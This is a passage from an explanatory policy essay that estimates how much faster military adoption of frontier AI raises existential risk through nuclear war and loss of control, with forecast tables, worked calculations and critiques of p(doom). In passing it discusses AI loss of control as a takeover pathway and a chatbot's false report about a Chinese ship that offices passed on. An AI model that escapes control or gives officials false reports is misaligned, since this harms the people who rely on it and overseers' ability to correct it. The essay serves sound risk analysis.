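| Same practitioners | AI kills over 10 million people | Before 2050 | None | 26% of them said 10% or more |
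| Same practitioners | AI causes human extinction | 50 years | None | Majority said under 1% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median 2% |
| Same experts | Same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | Median 10% |
| 272 AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | AI weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Five years | Existing practices continue | Mean 21% |
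| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None stated | None stated | 10% to 20% |

Many of these events overlap, so their forecasts should not be added together. If an AI error started a nuclear war that killed a billion people, that war could count towards the forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, AI-related catastrophe and harm from AI weapons, and adding the forecasts would count it three times. Experts in the Delphi study gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm to 18 of the 24 risks, and adding those 18 estimates would give a total of at least 180%.

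The number of deaths required for an event to count as a catastrophe ranges from none, where financial loss is enough, to more than eight billion. A high probability of catastrophe under the lowest threshold is therefore compatible with a tiny probability under the highest. To convert the probability of a nuclear catastrophe into the probability of an existential one, an analyst has to multiply it by *e*, the chance that the war becomes existential. Published estimates of *e* differ by a factor of 10,000.

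Estimates for different periods are hard to convert. A 10% chance over ten years equals about 1.05% a year if the danger is constant, and would compound to about 41% over 50 years. But Hubinger may think most of the danger lies in the years when superintelligence first appears, in which case the 50-year figure would be much closer to 10%. The 2% and 10% estimates also assume different conditions, slow and rapid AI progress, so they are not the ends of one range, and combining them requires a probability that progress will be rapid.

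Similar people can also give inconsistent answers to similar questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of about 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a smaller group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, a much lower threshold. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so the second figure should be higher unless the years from 2045 to 2050 are unusually dangerous. The tournament began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have raised the earlier answers.

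Models can also give different estimates from surveys. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and got a median of 0.9% a year. Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, that would compound to about 17%, more than three times the nuclear experts' forecast for a catastrophe from any kind of nuclear conflict.

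These gaps are larger than most of the policy effects that forecasters have estimated. If an analyst took the risk with military AI from one survey and the risk without it from another, the difference would probably reflect the surveys rather than the policy. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people for both forecasts. A similar survey could ask about the risk under the January 2026 strategy and under the same strategy with longer testing.

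## Calculating the increment and the limits of the result

Suppose the United States follows the fast approach of the January 2026 strategy until 2045. Under the alternative, it uses frontier AI for the same military purposes but tests each system for longer before fielding it. A rough estimate of the risk increment between these two policies must include at least two pathways, nuclear war and loss of control.

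### A worked estimate to 2045

For nuclear war, the baseline is the chance, under the alternative, that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The analyst multiplies it by the relative increase that the fast policy causes and by the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe. For loss of control, the baseline is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so the analyst multiplies it only by the relative increase. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

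| Pathway | Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Baseline | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| | Relative increase | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| | Chance of becoming existential | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| | Added risk (percentage points) | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| Loss of control | Baseline | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| | Relative increase | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| | Added risk (percentage points) | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
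| Both | Total (percentage points) | 0.00102 | 0.053 | 0.575 |

In the middle case, the sum is

0.03 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00053

or 0.053 percentage points, about one chance in 1,900. The low total is about one in 98,000 and the high total about one in 174.

The inputs for nuclear war are loosely tied to published figures. The baselines of 1% and 5% match the median estimates of superforecasters and nuclear experts in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues. The survey's results also imply that going without an agreement on AI in nuclear command would raise the risk by 7.5% to 25%, although that agreement is a different policy. The values for the chance that a nuclear war becomes an existential catastrophe are well within the published range of 0.001% to 10%.

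Much less evidence supports the inputs for loss of control. Published estimates of existential risk from AI include figures between 1% and 10%, but most cover different periods than the one used here. No study has estimated how much that risk would rise if militaries adopted AI faster, so the increases of 0.1%, 1% and 5% are guesses.

### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time, while the others keep their middle values, shows which guesses drive the result.

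| Input changed | Total with low value | Total with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for nuclear war | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Relative increase in nuclear war | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Chance that the war becomes existential | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Baseline for loss of control | 0.013 | 0.103 |
| Relative increase in loss of control | 0.008 | 0.253 |

Loss of control accounts for about 94% of the middle total (0.05 of the 0.053 points), although it has the least direct evidence of any pathway. That share depends on the guess that the policy raises the risk of loss of control by 1%, so it doesn't show that loss of control is the greater danger. If the true figure were 0.06%, the two pathways would contribute equally.

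Published estimates of the chance that a nuclear war becomes existential differ by a factor of 10,000, but going from the lowest to the highest raises the total only from 0.050 to 0.080 points. Settling the dispute about nuclear winter would therefore improve the estimate of the total far less than would good evidence on whether military use makes AI harder to control.

The war term is negative if the policy makes nuclear war less likely. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation if governments understand the risks better. Deterrence could have a larger effect. The nuclear experts' answers in the 2024 survey implied that cutting the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by five percentage points would lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 9%. If AI errors and bad advice raised that risk by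 10%, the two effects would nearly cancel (1.10 × 0.91 = 1.001). If an American lead cut the chance of an invasion by 15 points instead, the war term would be about −0.006 points.

With the middle inputs, however, no amount of deterrence could make the total negative. Abolishing nuclear war would lower the total by 0.03 points (3% × 1%), which is less than the 0.05 that loss of control adds. With the high values for the war baseline and the chance of becoming existential, a policy that made nuclear war 20% less likely would cancel those 0.05 points. Someone who thinks that fast adoption lowers existential risk overall must therefore believe that nuclear wars become existential fairly often, or that adoption hardly affects loss of control.

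The low and high totals are not the ends of a confidence interval. If the five inputs were independent and each had a 10% chance of being at or below its low value, all five would be that low only once in 100,000 cases. Extreme totals are more likely than that because the inputs are not independent. For example, a person who expects AI to be hard to control will probably choose high values for both loss-of-control inputs.

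### Dependent links

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the links of a pathway vary together. Suppose relations between the United States and its rivals are equally likely to be hostile or calm. In the hostile case, the war baseline is 5%, the relative increase is 18% and the chance of becoming existential is 1.8%. In the calm case, they are 1%, 2% and 0.2%. Their averages are the middle inputs of 3%, 10% and 1%, which multiply to 0.003 percentage points. But the war term averaged across the two cases is 0.008 points, because nearly all the danger comes from the hostile case.

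One pathway can also reduce the risk from another. In the middle case, the policy adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, which might destroy the data centres and chip factories that dangerous AI would need. If each extra war removed a 5% chance of an existential loss of control by 2045, the added chance of war would lower existential risk from AI by 0.015 percentage points, five times the existential risk it adds through war itself. A policy can therefore appear to lower existential risk and still be worse overall. No government should count this reduction as a benefit, since each war would kill more than 10 million people and might only delay the danger from AI.

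### Missing pathways and the wrong alternative

The estimate leaves out an AI-assisted coup that leads to permanent tyranny, military AI that helps someone engineer a pathogen, and any catastrophe after 2045. If each of these added 0.01 points, the middle total would rise from 0.053 to 0.083. The estimate also leaves out effects that might lower the total, such as military funding for research that makes civilian AI safer.

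An analyst can add any pathway that someone thinks of, but cannot know how many remain. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that, for frontier AI in general, nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone give each a probability. It recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes and then estimating their likelihood and losses. This would make the list longer but could not show that it was complete.

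The result depends as much on the alternative policy as on the list of pathways. Longer testing would leave AI in the same weapons, but if the alternative kept frontier AI out of weapons, the fast policy might raise the risk of loss of control by 3% rather than 1%, which would increase that term from 0.05 to 0.15 points. The result also depends on how long the policy lasts. If a later president reversed the strategy after three years, and the added risk was spread evenly over the 19 years to 2045, the middle total would fall to about 0.008 points. It would fall less if the first few years were the most dangerous.

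Even a carefully worded alternative is partly hypothetical, because armed forces would test their systems to some extent without any policy. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology raised a similar problem with p(doom), arguing that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want products that work, so there is no clear baseline in which capabilities grow and safety does not improve. Comparing two named policies avoids the need for such a baseline, but the analyst still has to guess how much testing each policy would produce in practice.

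### The chance that the model is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter when the stated probability is very small. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

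Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric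 ones.

Safety reports can also have such flaws. One analysis put the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived similar natural collisions, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist's even bolder spoken estimate that the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 1 in 10^40.

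The model behind the military estimate could easily be wrong, even if its arithmetic is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that the true increment in that case is 0.1 points. The low total then rises more than tenfold, from about 0.001 to 0.011 points (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1), while the middle total rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. A very low estimate therefore needs more support than a moderate one.

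Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error almost always raises a tiny probability, because it has little room to fall. This argument does not apply to an increment, which can be negative. If a faulty model hid a reduction of 0.1 points instead, the low total would become −0.009. Allowing for model error makes the probability of catastrophe under each policy less certain, and usually higher when the estimate was tiny, but does not show which policy is more dangerous.

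A separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce this uncertainty if it does not share the same flaw. A second analyst who uses this formula and asks the same experts for inputs adds little. A fault tree, a survey and a set of exercises with real officers would be less likely to share a flaw.

### Why nobody can check the answer

In the middle case, the policy raises the chance of an existential loss of control from 5.00% to 5.05%. To detect a difference that small, a statistician would need many comparable cases under each policy. For a test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is about

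*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 5.00% and *p*₂ = 5.05%, this comes to about 3 million cases in each group. Each case would be an entire world followed until 2045, and there is only one. Survival is almost equally likely under either policy (95.00% against 94.95%), so if that world survives, its survival will provide almost no evidence about which policy was safer.

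Forecasters' track records on other questions can't easily fill this gap. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably which forecaster was better.

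The example exaggerates the problem because it mixes rare events with common ones. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would already be evidence that they had overestimated the risk, since a true 1% risk would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The harder problem is that a good record of predicting rare coups or bank failures may be weak evidence of a person's ability to predict the behaviour of AI systems that do not exist yet.

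### Objections to numbers for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to estimate its probability the way insurers predict car accidents, from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI developers and governments will behave. Forecasters therefore have only personal judgement to rely on.

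They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the worry can grow among colleagues who share it. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure.

These criticisms apply more to loss of control than to nuclear war, for which there is at least a record of crises and false alarms. But loss of control makes up 94% of the middle total, so they apply to almost all of it. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, for example by limiting the release of open AI models. That argument has less force here because a government that tests its own weapons for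 longer mainly restricts itself.

They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that someone who considers the estimates unreliable can't be confident about this either. The reader is right, and the same objection applies to Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

Another objection draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A single probability doesn't show how much of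 the answer comes from the randomness of the roll and how much from ignorance about the die. A probability of losing control of military AI mostly reflects this kind of ignorance.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that when humanity also faces a high risk in every later century, surviving this one is worth less, because the future is probably short anyway. If the risk is a constant *R* per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*R* centuries. An increment *d* then costs, on average,

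*d* / *R* centuries of human future

If existential risk stays at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, the middle total of 0.053 percentage points shortens humanity's expected future by about four months. If the risk falls to one in 1,000 per century once people have dealt with today's dangers, the loss is about 53 years. Supporters of the astronomical view therefore need to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall and stay low. Thorstad doubts that they have shown this.

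A huge potential loss can also make a weak argument look strong. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that existential framing "distorts the arithmetic", because almost any sacrifice seems acceptable when the alternative is extinction. It contrasts this with the scientists who in 1942 investigated whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself. Their approach is a good model where a calculation can settle the question. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the behaviour of armies and future AI systems, so requiring equally firm evidence before acting would always favour the existing policy.

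The estimate may also distract officials from work that makes sense whether the increment is 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points, such as filling posts in the division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines. Officials could argue over the figure for a year while that division still lacked most of its staff.

### What the numbers are good for

Officials have to choose a policy whether or not anyone can calculate its risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to go ahead. When doing nothing also has consequences, officials have to work with rough and contested judgements.

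Writing those judgements down lets other people see and question what a decision assumes. Suppose an official accepts the middle inputs for the war pathway and the 5% baseline for loss of control, and defends the fast policy because it prevents nuclear war. Even if the policy prevented every nuclear war, it would reduce existential risk by only 0.03 percentage points through that pathway. The official must therefore believe either that the policy raises the risk of loss of control by less than 0.6% relative to the baseline, or that benefits other than a lower existential risk justify it. Either belief may be reasonable.

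Analysts can also use numbers to find where they disagree. Suppose two analysts agree on every middle input except how much the policy raises the risk of loss of control, which one puts at 0.1% and the other at 5%. Their totals are 0.008 and 0.253 points. They can then look for evidence on that input instead of arguing about nuclear winter. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tool built for this purpose. It breaks the threat from AI into a tree of pathways, lets users enter their own probabilities and shows how sensitive their conclusions are to each assumption. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that stated probabilities let people track how opinions change as evidence arrives.

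When the stakes are large, small increments matter even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, an increment of 0.053 percentage points would add an average of about 4.2 million deaths, and the low total would add about 82,000. These are averages over possible futures, not predictions. In both cases, the most likely number of deaths from an existential catastrophe is zero.

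Such reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of the story, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of AI as a whole, but the increment from one military policy may be very small. The low estimate for the war pathway is one in five million, which is smaller than the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign.

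Ord and colleagues address the worry that taking every remote possibility seriously would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities balance. Military AI has known mechanisms that could raise the risk, such as false reports, and others that could lower it, such as deterrence. There is no reason to expect these to balance exactly, so an analyst has to examine them.

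### Ranges and degrees of ignorance

The simplest replacement for a point estimate is a range. Reporting 0.001 to 0.58 percentage points is more honest than reporting 0.053, and the range could start below zero if it included deterrence. But a range this wide could be used to justify almost any decision. It is more useful when the analyst also names the input that accounts for most of its width.

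Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for it, "plausibility" is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between the two is ignorance. An expert who thinks the matter is well understood might say 5% because 5% of the evidence points to catastrophe and 95% points against it, which makes belief and plausibility both 5%. Another expert, who thinks the matter needs more research, might have only 0.1% for and 1.9% against, and be ignorant about the other 98%. The probability is still 5%, because 0.1% is one-twentieth of the 2% that the expert does have evidence about, but plausibility is now 98.1%.

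Lohn acknowledges that experts may be no better at judging their ignorance than at judging probabilities, and that the result depends heavily on how the analyst interprets and combines their answers. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and the rest of their judgement is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule gives 4.2%. The questions are worth asking, but the combined figure is no more objective than p(doom).

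### Ranking policies and watching for warning signs

Analysts can sometimes rank policies without knowing the total risk. Suppose one policy raises the chance of nuclear war by 10% and another raises it by 5%. If the baseline chance of war and the chance that a war becomes existential are the same for both, the first policy adds twice as much existential risk through war, whatever those two chances are. Requiring someone to check the evidence without AI before forces board a rival's ship would lower the risk from war and probably leave the risk of losing control of AI unchanged. A policy with this rule is therefore better than the same policy without it, unless the delay does more harm than the errors it prevents.

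Rankings become less certain when a setting lowers one term and raises another. Longer tests, for example, may reduce both errors and misalignment but weaken deterrence. An analyst can still check whether the ranking holds across the plausible inputs. With the middle inputs, cutting the loss-of-control term by 10% lowers the risk by 0.005 points, compared with 0.003 points for a 10% cut in the nuclear war term. If the increase in loss of control is 0.1% instead of 1%, the order reverses.

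Some steps in a pathway happen often enough to measure. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters by comparing its predictions with smaller, more frequent accidents. Suppose a command rechecks a year of AI-assisted intelligence reports and finds 40 false ones, and its analysts had missed eight of them, or 20%. If they miss 16 of 40 the next year, the miss rate has doubled to 40%. With a sample of 80 false reports, rather than 6 million worlds, that change is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

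Warning signs are most useful when officials decide in advance how they will respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends tracking a few indicators of AI progress, such as how long systems can work autonomously, and tying them to decision points. A command could do the same with errors, for instance by halting the spread of a model if analysts miss more than 30% of its false reports. For nuclear forces, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports on the use of AI tools and independent audits, which matter because units have reasons to hide their mistakes. But an indicator covers only one early link in the chain of events leading to catastrophe, and a falling error rate would not show that a model was aligned.

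### Setting a limit on risk

A government could also set a limit on the risk it will tolerate and require evidence that a policy stays below it. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, assuming a world population of 6.5 billion and an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The probability of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a low figure.

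For today's population of eight billion, the same limit would allow an increment of about 0.0000125 percentage points. The low total is about 80 times that, so the limit, applied strictly, would rule out the fast policy on all three estimates. It might also rule out the slower policy, because nobody could show that delay adds less than 0.0000125 percentage points to the risk that nuclear war becomes an existential catastrophe. A strict limit on existential risk gives little guidance when every option, including waiting, might exceed it.

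A looser limit is hard to apply because the estimates vary so widely. If a government tolerated an increase of 0.01 points, the policy would pass on the low estimate and fail on the middle one. Limits work better for measurable quantities, such as the rate of false warnings or the time available to check a target. Choosing these limits is a political decision, since people in other countries would also bear the risk.

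### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a framework that needs no probability of extinction:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means who or what could cause harm, and with what capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let the harm happen, and consequence means the resulting damage. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, the threat was a forceful Chinese response to a boarding, the vulnerability was a chain of offices that passed on a chatbot's mistake, and the consequence could have ranged from a diplomatic protest to a war.

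The framework helps officials find a part of the problem they can change. In the Federation of American Scientists' Cold War examples, hotlines made the two sides less vulnerable to misunderstanding, and limits on arsenals were meant to reduce the consequences if deterrence failed. Better checks on AI-assisted intelligence would likewise reduce vulnerability even if rivals stayed as hostile. Food reserves would reduce the consequences of a nuclear war without making one less likely.

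Multiplying the three factors suggests more precision than the framework has. If AI raised each factor by 10%, the formula would give a 33% increase in risk, but the factors affect each other. A rival that sees a weakness may become more willing to exploit it, and an attack can create new enemies. The Federation of American Scientists therefore treats the formula as a heuristic. It also recommends asking what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. A few years of audits might provide enough evidence about false intelligence reports, but the decisive evidence about an irreversible loss of control could arrive too late.
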